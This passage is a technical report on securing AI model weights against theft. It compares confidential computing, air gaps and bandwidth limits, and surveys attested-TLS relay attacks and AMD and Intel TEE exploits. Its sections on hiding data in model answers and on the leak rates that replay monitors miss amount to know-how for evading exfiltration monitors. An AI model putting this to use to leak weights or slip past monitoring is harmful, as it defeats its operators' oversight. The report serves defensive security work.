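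The best countermeasure is a **reproducible build**, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. This has to work at every stage, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. Where it does not, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this is less conclusive. Neither method helps if the attacker has changed the source code, for example from a developer's workstation, or has planted code in a library that everyone uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs.

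### Overused keys and stolen ciphertext

Overusing a key is a risk for stored weights as well as for traffic between CPU and GPU, because the weight files are so large. If two messages encrypted under the same AES-GCM key share an initialisation vector, an attacker can learn how their contents differ and may be able to forge other messages. When software picks the vectors at random, NIST allows about 4.3 billion messages per key, which keeps an accidental repeat very unlikely.

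If a storage system encrypts each four-kilobyte block as a separate message, that allowance covers about 17.6 terabytes, or eight full copies of a two-terabyte model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that encrypting the same weights again may use up the allowance. Larger blocks let it cover more data, and a new data key for every copy gives each copy its own allowance. With envelope encryption, creating these keys adds almost no overhead.

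Even perfect key handling does not stop a thief from copying the ciphertext and keeping it for years, an attack known as **harvest now, decrypt later**. The owner can switch to a new key, but this does not affect the stolen copy. Destroying K would make that copy useless, provided that nobody has kept D and the ciphers remain unbroken.

Quantum computers are the best-known long-term threat. Cryptographers expect AES with 32-byte keys to withstand them, but the older public-key methods that TLS and key-release systems have relied on would not. A thief could therefore record the key-release exchange along with the ciphertext, then break the exchange later to recover D. Operators can counter this by using quantum-resistant methods for the exchange, but this protects only keys that they have not already sent using the older methods.

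The size of the weights also protects them less once the ciphertext has been stolen, because a 32-byte key crosses a one-megabit-per-second link in less than a millisecond. If the encrypted weights are in ordinary cloud storage, a thief can copy them from there and needs only the key from the guarded machines. An outbound bandwidth limit then helps little unless it also covers the storage holding the ciphertext.

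### Attested TLS and the relay attack

In the release protocol above, the service encrypts D to a public key inside the signed report. Many products instead use attested TLS, which attaches the report to a TLS connection, the kind that encrypts most web traffic, and sends secrets through that connection. A model's owner might use it to upload a key or the weights to a TEE.

The owner then has to know that the TEE described in the report is the machine at the other end of the connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which put attestation reports into TLS certificates, already warned of **relay attacks**, in which a compromised machine presents another machine's report as its own. Researchers distinguish these from diversion attacks, which redirect the connection to a machine the client did not intend.

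A server can attest before, during or after the handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on their keys. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, report a formal analysis of attestation during the handshake. They described the protocol in ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection. Four of them place a single value in the report:

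- a random number that the client sends as part of TLS;
- a separate random number that the client sends for attestation;
- an "early exporter", a value that TLS derives at the start of the handshake;
- the server's public key.

The other three combine the attestation number with the exporter, with the public key, or with both. None of the seven prevented relay attacks.

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain the attack on their own product, Cocos AI, which combined the attestation number with the public key:

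1. The client sends its random number. An attacker who controls the host intercepts it and forwards it to the real TEE.
2. The TEE generates a temporary key pair and returns a genuine report that covers the public key and the random number.
3. The attacker, who has extracted the matching private key from the TEE, uses it to complete the handshake with the client himself.
4. The client finds the signature, random number, public key and software hashes all correct, and sends its secrets to the attacker.

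The third step is critical because a TEE is designed to keep such keys from the host. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but stress that the attacker must first break the TEE's isolation. Sardar and colleagues reply that an attacker can also learn a key if the software generated it badly. They cite AMD's Zen 5 processors, some of which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. They do not claim that anyone has used this flaw against an attested TLS product.

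Other researchers consider a binding to the server's key adequate as long as the private key stays secret. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls bindings that use only a random number weak, because an attacker can reuse that number in his own connection, but describes those that include the server's certificate as robust. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) similarly argues that the keys and the readable data stay inside the approved TEE if an attacker only forwards encrypted traffic and the connection still ends there.

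These positions are compatible because Sardar and colleagues ask what security remains when the temporary key leaks, while the others assume that it doesn't leak. For model weights, this assumption matters less than the severity scores suggest. An attacker who can read a temporary key from a TEE's memory may well be able to read D there too, and would not need the relay. The weaker bindings are more dangerous because an attacker can exploit them without reading the TEE's memory.

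The reference protocol for key release also resists a simple relay attack. An attacker who forwards a TEE's report receives D encrypted to that TEE's public key and cannot decrypt it. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, published by Anjuna, a vendor with an interest in the matter, likewise recommends completing attestation before supplying any secrets. It argues that the flaw affects one style of binding rather than confidential computing as a whole.

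### Which products were affected

The makers of Cocos AI acknowledged the relay attack in February 2026 and published a security advisory on 23 March. The vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, followed three days later, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The advisory and the record concerned Cocos AI, but the analysis also covered several other products. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed one of them, Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the review did not find the relay attack and used no formal methods.

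Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* announced a stronger binding in version 0.9.0, which ties the report to keys from the handshake. The other entries below follow Sardar and colleagues' September 2026 account.

| Product | Binding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attestation number and public key | Stronger binding in version 0.9.0 |
| Meta's Private Processing | At first the TLS random number, later an attestation number and public key | Still vulnerable |
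| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Attestation number and public key | Company published an advisory in July; still vulnerable |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's sample code | Attestation number and public key | Consortium archived the code in July |
| Privasys | Report not tied to the connection | Moved attestation to after the handshake in September |

Some of the later advisories describe simpler mistakes. One version of Cocos AI could accept a report from an AMD machine even if the field that should bind the report to the connection was empty or missing. That flaw received a severity score of 9.1, and an attacker could exploit it without an extracted key.

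The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, has a working group on attested TLS. The proponents of one proposal for attestation during the handshake withdrew it in July 2026. A successor is still under discussion. Sardar and colleagues consider it vulnerable too, because it binds the report only to public values, not to a secret both sides share. Their paper is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed.

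Sardar argues that secure attestation within the handshake would require deep changes to TLS, which the working group's charter forbids. Sardar therefore favours attestation after the handshake, which Google, Microsoft and the confidential-computing platform SCONE already use. The client should make the first check immediately after the handshake and send nothing sensitive until that check succeeds. It can also repeat the check during a long connection.

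*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes an alternative, TLSLatch, which binds the attestation report to the temporary value that the server contributes to the current key exchange, without changing the TLS software. It still depends on the operating system inside the virtual machine being trustworthy. It also would not meet the demand for a shared secret, because the value is public.

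ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its own record of the vulnerability. A spokesperson for Germany's BSI told *The Register* that confidential computing alone cannot provide digital sovereignty and does not remove the dependence on other services such as key management. That dependence applies to model weights too, as the edited cloud policy shows.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Controlling who can obtain the key is hardest for developers when customers want to run a model on their own servers. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

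The protocol closely resembles the release protocol above. The protected program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU's attestation, along with the GPU's where the conditions require it, links the challenge to the program's hash and to a key the program will use to receive the data key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, freshness and any revocations, then encrypts the data key so that only that program can decrypt it. The developer can withdraw access later, but this does not recover weights already copied out of the TEE.

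OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Comparing builds this way can reveal a tampered build system.

The public demonstration tests much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing all 91 shows that the code follows the protocol's logic, but a developer still has to test the actual machines. Pogorelec also notes that if an attacker has extracted an attestation key from a chip, no key broker can detect the forged reports by checking signatures.

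### Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would avoid releasing D to the server. If a server holds two encrypted weights, $E(w_1)$ and $E(w_2)$, and two unencrypted numbers from a prompt, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a suitable cipher lets it calculate $E(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ without decrypting anything. Language models consist largely of such sums of products, so in principle the method works for them.

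Homomorphic encryption is hard to use on large models because it requires so much computation. A conventional model with one trillion parameters needs roughly two trillion multiplications and additions for each token, and homomorphic encryption replaces each one with work on much larger encrypted objects. In the common schemes, each operation also adds a little noise to the ciphertext. After a number of operations, the server has to reduce the noise with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, or the result becomes unreadable. The server also has to approximate any function in the model that isn't built from sums and products.

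Pattern Labs and Anthropic put no figure on the slowdown, and their reference design decrypts the weights in full.

Faster homomorphic encryption would still leave a key to protect. The server's answers come out encrypted, and the key that decrypts them also decrypts the weights. Some machine has to use that key on each answer before the user can read it. The owner could keep the key off the GPU servers, but a public chatbot would need it on a machine that the network can reach.

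## Which remote attacks each defence stops, path by path

A remote attacker who wants to use a stolen model has to copy the weights to their own computer, either in readable form or as ciphertext with the decryption key. How well each defence prevents this depends on where the attack starts. The comparison below is based on reasoning about the two designs, not on measurements, and assumes that the hardware works as its makers intend.

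An operator could protect a model in three ways. With confidential computing alone, the model runs in TEEs on connected servers, the encrypted weights are in cloud storage, and a key service releases the data key after attestation. With an air gap alone, the model runs on ordinary servers with no outside connection, and the weights are readable in the servers' memory. When the operator combines the two, the TEEs, the key service and every encrypted copy of the weights are behind the air gap.

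### Five footholds

Suppose first that an attacker tricks an engineer into giving up a password. Under confidential computing, what he gets depends on the account's permissions. An account that can only read the storage bucket gives him ciphertext, but one that can change the key policy gives him the weights, as in the case of the stolen administrator account. So does an account that can reach an unprotected copy, such as the output of an ordinary training run. Anthropic limits what an attacker can do with a single login by requiring two-party control. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. With an air gap, the attacker can't use the password from outside because he can't connect to the system.

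The second foothold is control of the host, which TEEs are built to withstand. The attacker sees only ciphertext, but *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) warns that a single server or accelerator outside the protected environment breaks this protection. An air gap alone gives no such protection once malicious code has crossed it. In TunnelS, an attack the paper cites, a host with control of the drivers copied GPU memory while the connection to the GPU was idle, without interrupting the model. Behind an air gap, however, the attacker can't see what the malicious code finds or send it new commands, so the code has to locate the weights and a way out by itself.

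An attacker may also run his own code inside the TEE by exploiting a flaw in the serving software, which reads text from strangers and depends on an operating system and large libraries such as PyTorch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about the small programs a TEE uses to contact the key service or look up network addresses, because a hostile host can reply with malformed data. Attestation still succeeds after such an attack, and the attacker can read the weights and send them out through the channel that carries the model's answers. A remote attacker cannot submit a malicious prompt to an air-gapped model. A file that staff carry in could trigger the same flaw, but the attacker's code would have no network over which to send out the weights.

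If confidential computing is the only defence, an attacker who controls the key policy can get the weights, however they gained that control. A model behind an air gap can run without a key service. If the operator uses both defences, a remote attacker can't reach the policy, and a leaked key is useless to them as long as no encrypted copy of the weights exists outside the air gap.

The last foothold is a poisoned update, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software before its developer signs it. A valid signature shows who released the update and that nobody has changed it since, but the code may still be harmful. Anthropic requires signed changes in its most sensitive code and additional reviews for some of them, and only the reviews could catch this attack. If the update changes the host's software, a TEE still keeps the weights encrypted. If it changes the software inside the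 TEE, the attacker's code passes attestation and receives the data key, as with a compromised build system. An air gap doesn't keep the update out either, since staff carry it across.

| Attacker's foothold | Confidential computing alone | Air gap alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen employee login | Ciphertext only, unless the account can change the key policy or reach an unprotected copy | Nothing to log in to from outside | Nothing to log in to from outside |
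| Control of the host | Ciphertext only | Readable weights, no network out | Ciphertext only, no network out |
| Code inside the TEE (or, without a TEE, inside the serving software) | Readable weights and a network out | Attack must arrive in a carried file; readable weights, no network out | Attack must arrive in a carried file; readable weights, no network out |
| Control of the key policy | Data key, which opens the stored ciphertext | No key policy needed to run the model | Policy out of reach from outside |
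| Poisoned but validly signed update | Host software: ciphertext only. TEE software: readable weights and a network out | Readable weights, no network out | Host software: ciphertext only. TEE software: readable weights. No network out in either case |

### Reading the weights and sending them out

A TEE keeps the host out, but its own authorised software has to read the weights and send output. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require that this software use the weights only as inference requires and not leak them through its interface. The hardware does not enforce this rule, so the owner has to rely on code audits and a short list of services that the TEE may contact.

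Even a complete list of permitted operations may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues describe composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. For example, a program that serves a model must be able to copy numbers between buffers and send a buffer to a user. They find that current AI accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such combinations.

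On an air-gapped machine, any code may be able to read the weights, but none of it can send them over a network. This holds even if the serving software is full of bugs, whereas one serious bug inside a TEE can give an attacker both the weights and a network connection.

This is why the table shows complete remote paths to the weights under confidential computing alone and none under a strict air gap. The air gap's advantage depends on attackers having no practical way to move terabytes without a network, so the size of what they have to move matters a great deal.

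### Terabytes of weights and 32 bytes of key

At one byte per parameter, instead of the two assumed earlier, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. The table compares how long a thief would need to move these weights or a key with uninterrupted use of the whole channel.

| Channel speed | All the weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Under a microsecond |
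| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Under a millisecond |
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 bit per second | 254,000 years | About four minutes |

Encryption shrinks the secret an attacker has to extract by a factor of about 31 billion, from the weights to a key. A covert channel that carries a few bits per second is therefore too slow to steal the weights but fast enough to steal a key.

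The key is useful only to a thief who also has the encrypted weights, but an operator relying on confidential computing alone has to assume that a thief can copy them. An operator who uses both defences can recreate this weakness by keeping an encrypted backup in the cloud, because code behind the air gap then has to leak only the 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights. On this point, the combination would be weaker than an air gap whose operator keeps no copy outside.

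Even if the data key is erased from the TEE after loading, code that has taken over the approved program may be able to request it again with a genuine attestation report. Taking the key service offline between loads prevents this until the next restart.

### Limiting how much can leave

An outbound bandwidth limit is a third control, between an open connection and an air gap. The operator keeps the connection but caps how much data can leave through it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that, whatever they have compromised inside.

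A cap on outbound bandwidth addresses the main weakness of confidential computing, which is that code inside the TEE could still read the weights. At one megabit per second, that code would need three months to send them, and the operator might notice in that time. The cap must cover all servers together, because 10,000 compromised servers each sending a different part at that rate would need only about 13 minutes.

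Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes how an operator might build an upload limit. An inner data centre holds the weights and generates the answers, and an outer one communicates with users. The cable between them physically cannot carry fast uploads, and several independent devices, ideally from different manufacturers, count the data passing through it. The operator also has to account for information hidden in the timing of messages.

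The author, who does not claim to be a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force attackers to resort to physical theft, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Even if the limits work, an attacker who controls the data centre can run the model there unsupervised without stealing it.

AI developers have begun to use these limits. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published with its Claude Opus 4 model, reports preliminary controls on outbound bandwidth. The company expects them eventually to make theft very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. But its accompanying report excludes state attackers from the scope of these protections. It also calls the limits a step towards air-gapped networks, which may eventually be necessary to protect the weights.

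### Whether the weights are large enough

Bandwidth limits work only if the weights are much larger than the output users need, an assumption the SL5 draft states. Otherwise, a cap high enough to deliver that output would also let an attacker copy out the weights.

Redwood Research tests this with a hypothetical future model whose compressed weights take up 10¹⁴ bytes. If the model wrote a short, 100,000-token book for each of eight billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would compress to 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. But in Redwood's experiments with small models, compression reached somewhat less than one bit per token and seemed unlikely to get below 0.1 without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights.

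The assumption looks weaker still for a popular service with today's models. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers a model with 1.8 trillion two-byte parameters, or 28.8 trillion bits. If 100 million daily users each receive ten pages of text, the service sends out 24 trillion bits a day without compression, nearly the size of the model. Even if the operator compressed the text tenfold, the service would send out as much data as the weights contain every 12 days.

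A thief could not use all of that traffic, because most of it consists of real answers to real users. Brown and colleagues assume that he has compromised the server and hides data in the answers to accounts he controls. They estimate the number of days he needs as

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

where $M$ is the size of the weights in bits, $c$ is the fraction left after compression, $E$ is the number of bits each user receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts he controls, and $s$ is the share of their traffic that can carry hidden data. With their upper estimates of 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth, the formula gives the following times.

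| Daily output per user | Weights uncompressed | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. A limit high enough for speech or video hardly slows the thief, so the operator should produce these on a separate server. The protected model can send text to that server, which converts it to speech, and the limit then applies only to the text.

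A longer theft is also more likely to be discovered. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives the thief a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected in the uncompressed text case and an 83% chance in the compressed one. The daily figure is a guess, and they acknowledge that it ignores how greater activity might make the attacker easier to notice.

### How far each side can compress

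A model compressed for ordinary use must still run fast enough to be useful. A thief can compress it more aggressively and repair the damage later by retraining it on his own computers. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. After they compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% originally. The retraining used only about 0.01% as much data as the original training.

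They claim compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but their results support only the lower end of that range. At 0.58 bits per parameter, close to the 1/32 in the table above, the small model's score fell to 48.4%. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits, although it received much less retraining. The most extreme figure, for a 70-billion-parameter model, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody ran the full tests on that model. Much larger models may compress better or worse.

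Many operators also already store their weights at one byte per parameter or less, so a thief gains less by compressing them. For the one-trillion-parameter model above, compression to 1.15 bits per parameter would shorten a theft at one megabit per second from 93 days to 13. The defender would have much less time, but the rate limit would still be useful.

The operator can use compression too, and text compresses more easily than weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced chatbot conversations to about 10% of their size with a small language model adapted to different topics, compared with 18% without adaptation. They also propose stricter limits for more capable models. In the extreme case, the strongest model sends only yes-or-no answers to a weaker one outside, which writes the reply to the user.

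This last idea needs better evidence. With ten such answers from Claude Opus, the weaker Claude Haiku corrected between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus had solved, depending on the test. But Haiku corrected almost as many, between 6% and 67%, when it answered its own questions, so most of the benefit seems to come from Haiku checking its own work. Opus also had the correct solutions for reference, which it would not have in real use. The same techniques could also help a thief steal other valuable information through a narrow channel.

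The operator might instead make the weights harder to steal in pieces. Redwood Research suggested rearranging them regularly without changing the model's behaviour, so that parts stolen on different days would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo much of a similar scheme and restore a single layer with few resources, though rebuilding the whole model this way was much harder. Training a model to resist compression raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%. A hidden watermark worked better, but it only helps trace a model after the theft.

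### Checking the answers for hidden data

A limit on volume treats all output alike. The operator can also check whether the answers are what the model should have produced. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a computer derives this randomness from a starting number, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this in three steps:

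1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A trusted server replays a random selection of them, which the attacker cannot predict.
3. The security team investigates tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose with that seed.

Some mismatches occur without an attack, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. These differences can reverse the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. A thief can hide data in these close choices, so the check can limit the leak but can't stop it.

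On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity for hidden data, which would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, stealing one terabyte through traffic of 1,000 gigabits a day takes 200 days instead of one. Those times are correct only if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day. With gigabits, the theft would take more than four years instead of eight days. The paper gives the rate of false alarms as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.

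The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the replay server is honest, nobody tampers with the records, and the attacker has no side channel.

An operator also needs to decide when to raise the alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous was useless in practice, because it went off on nearly all harmless streams of 250 answers and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. This result is consistent with the earlier bound on capacity, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence from many answers.

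Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence over time. Their monitor first measures how often harmless answers contain mismatches and how close the competing tokens were. It then increases a suspicion score when mismatches become more frequent than expected. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, but only while the prompts and the serving system resemble those used for calibration.

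In tests on four models, the monitor caught every thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could stay within the closest choices, and the results then varied by model. The monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers on Qwen3-32B, but it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose harmless answers contain more mismatches.

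At that undetected rate, and with answers of about 280 tokens, it would take roughly 940 billion answers to leak one trillion one-byte parameters, but only about 30 to leak a 256-bit key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that leaks this slow may be impractical for bulk theft but can still expose small secrets. A replay check is therefore unlikely to help much more than a bandwidth limit once the ciphertext is available elsewhere.

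The replay server needs its own copy of the weights, so the operator has another machine to protect. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that it could be fully air-gapped. This is more practical than air-gapping the public service because the replay server has no users to answer.

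## Laboratory attacks that need only software control of the host

The comparison of attack paths assumed that the hardware works as its makers intend, so an attacker who controls the host sees only ciphertext. Experiments on AMD's confidential virtual machines have repeatedly contradicted this assumption. In 2026, researchers published at least seven attacks in which a hostile host reads or alters a protected virtual machine, or forges its attestation report, without physical access to the server. Intel's TDX also leaked information, but in the experiments described here the host only observed the TDX virtual machine.

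Most of these attacks require control of the hypervisor, which an intruder can gain over a network. Some also require a modified UEFI, the firmware that starts the server (often still called the BIOS). AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted. Modifying the UEFI is harder, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) points out that the baseboard management controller, which has its own network connection, can rewrite it.

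These attacks on the CPU also endanger weights on a GPU, which pass through the virtual machine in readable form.

### StackWarp

A program stores return addresses and temporary values in a region of memory called the stack, and the processor keeps a pointer to the top of it. AMD's processors track changes to this pointer with a circuit called the stack engine. An undocumented control bit turns the engine off for a whole physical core. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), a core runs two threads at once, so the hypervisor can run its own code on the same core as the victim's.

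In *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026), the attacker flips the bit to turn off the stack engine while the victim is writing to its stack. The write reaches memory, but the stack pointer doesn't move until the engine is turned back on. The attacker can choose how far to shift the pointer, up to 640 bytes at a time. The victim then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place in its program, even though the attacker has never seen its memory.

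Zhang and colleagues used StackWarp to recover an RSA private key from one faulty signature, log in through OpenSSH without the password, gain administrator rights, and run their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. From the kernel, an attacker could read the weights. The attacker does not need to forge the attestation report, because it describes the software at launch, which the attacker does not change.

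The researchers found the fault in eight processors, from AMD's first Zen generation to Zen 5. They report successful attacks on fully patched Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, although the only Zen 5 chip they list is a desktop model without AMD's virtual machine protection. AMD has fixed the fault with new microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. Turning SMT off also stops the attack, and an owner can check this setting in the attestation report.

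### How Fabricked leaves memory protection unset

AMD builds its server processors from several small chips connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. Every memory request carries an address, which may belong to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The fabric keeps separate lists of routes for the two.

A small co-processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), runs only firmware that AMD has signed. It sets up confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. It also fills in the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each four-kilobyte page of memory and who may access it. The hardware checks this table before allowing an access. The table is in main memory, so some of its entries protect the pages that hold it.

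A normal start has three stages:

1. The PSP starts first. It sets the routes to main memory, which the other processors cannot change afterwards.
2. A processor core runs the UEFI, which sets the routes to devices and then asks the PSP to lock them.
3. The hypervisor asks the PSP to turn on SEV-SNP. The PSP writes the initial entries of the RMP, and from then on the hypervisor cannot write to the table directly.

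AMD does not trust the UEFI, yet it relied on the UEFI to request the lock. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, exploit this as follows:

1. A modified UEFI skips the request, so the hypervisor can still change the device routes after the server has started.
2. The hypervisor prepares the memory where the RMP will be, writing entries of its own choice. Nothing protects that memory yet.
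3. It adds a device route that covers the same addresses but leads to no device.
4. It asks the PSP to turn on SEV-SNP, and the PSP sends out the correct entries. For requests from the PSP, the fabric checks the device routes before the memory routes, so it sends the entries nowhere and discards them.
5. The PSP receives no error and reports that SEV-SNP is on.
6. Requests from the ordinary processor cores still follow the memory routes. The cores therefore find the hypervisor's entries and treat them as the genuine table.

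The false entries leave the table itself writable, so the hypervisor can later change the protection of any page. The researchers used this to turn on debug mode in a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it. The PSP then decrypts the machine's memory at the hypervisor's request. They also made a malicious virtual machine present an attestation report that described a harmless one.

Debug mode exposes whatever the running virtual machine holds, including weights on their way to the GPU. An attacker who cannot reach the server that runs the model can still use a forged report, because a key service that accepts the report would send the data key to the attacker's own virtual machine. That virtual machine could be on any vulnerable AMD server, including one the attacker has bought, unless the service accepts only particular chips.

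Schlüter and colleagues tested the attack on one Zen 5 server processor, the EPYC 9135. They did not try it on rented cloud machines, because providers restrict changes to the firmware and a mistake could have disabled the server. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products but also lists fixes for older servers.

### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

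*RMPocalypse*, published in October 2025, was a predecessor of Fabricked. In that attack, the hypervisor prepared changes to the RMP in the processor's cache, waited for the PSP to finish its work, and then let the cached data overwrite the table. Three later attacks misuse the interconnect in other ways.

**BreakFAST** is a confused deputy attack that uses the PSP's privileges. The PSP can write to memory-protection registers that the hypervisor cannot. However, the hypervisor can make the PSP carry out routine operations at addresses it supplies. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) change where those addresses lead, so that a routine write to main memory lands in a protected register instead. They used this to turn off the check that keeps devices out of a virtual machine's memory, then forged an attestation report and enabled debug mode. The attack works without a modified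 UEFI, takes 1 to 25 milliseconds, and succeeded every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

**Staleus** interferes with caching rather than with the routes. Processor cores keep recent changes in their caches before writing them to main memory, and a request from the PSP normally checks the caches first. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) identifies a setting that lets the hypervisor make the PSP skip that check. The PSP then reads outdated data, or an old value from a cache overwrites what the PSP has just written.

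They used this to alter the page where the PSP stores a virtual machine's attestation data and debug setting. This let them enable debug mode in a machine that had passed attestation, inject code, and bias the Linux random number generator. Biasing the generator could also make the virtual machine's keys predictable.

AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* argues that a practical attack requires precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate on both a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor, so timing was not a significant obstacle in their tests.

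**Mior**, from a team at ETH Zurich, resembles Fabricked but sends the PSP's writes to a graphics card instead of discarding them. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes the PSP reads the values back to check them. The card can return the expected values while part of the real table in main memory stays unset. The team enabled debug mode in all 1,000 attempts and also produced false attestation reports.

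Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the UEFI and a device such as a graphics card. AI servers already contain graphics cards, so the last requirement probably adds little protection. The attack worked even with ciphertext hiding enabled, an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory.

### Skyfall and the theft of a signing seed

Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, can read data but not change it. It builds on a group of AMD flaws from 2025 that leak information through instruction timing. The hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. By the time the start fails, the processor has already copied part of the machine's saved state into its cache, and it skips the usual cleanup. The hypervisor can then read the leftover data through the timing flaws.

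The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, they modified the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which a real attacker could not do from outside. They argue that a hypervisor could use a known technique to run the machine one instruction at a time until the key appears. The demonstration is less complete than Mior's, but a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only one short key to decrypt them.

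Shen and Qin's attack targets the attestation system itself on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. AMD designed the signing key there to depend on the firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware cannot pass as an updated one. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed $s_{255}$ and applies a one-way function $H$ repeatedly:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware version $v$ receives $s_v$. It can compute the secrets of older versions by applying $H$ again, but cannot invert $H$ to obtain those of newer versions. The scheme therefore depends on keeping the root seed secret.

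Shen and Qin first exploited a firmware decryption flaw, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly blocked writes to related fuses, and they used this to recover the seed. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host and a way to replace its firmware. The researchers used the baseboard management controller to replace it.

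With the seed, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions newer than the one on the stolen chip, and he no longer needs the server to do it. A later firmware update does not help, because the new version's signing key comes from the same seed. The owner of the weights would have to stop accepting reports from that chip, or from all Milan processors if he could not tell which chips were affected.

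### TDXRay and side channels on Intel processors

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a host can observe which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses without breaking into it. The host manages the virtual machine's memory pages and shares the processor's caches with it. By combining information from both, the host can locate each access to within 64 bytes, although the data stay encrypted.

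This is enough to reconstruct a user's prompt. Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer looks up each word or fragment in a table to find its number. Different words are in different places in the table, so the sequence of accesses reveals the text. According to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on defences, the attacker has to locate the table only once each time the program starts, and the reconstructed prompts are over 90% similar to the originals.

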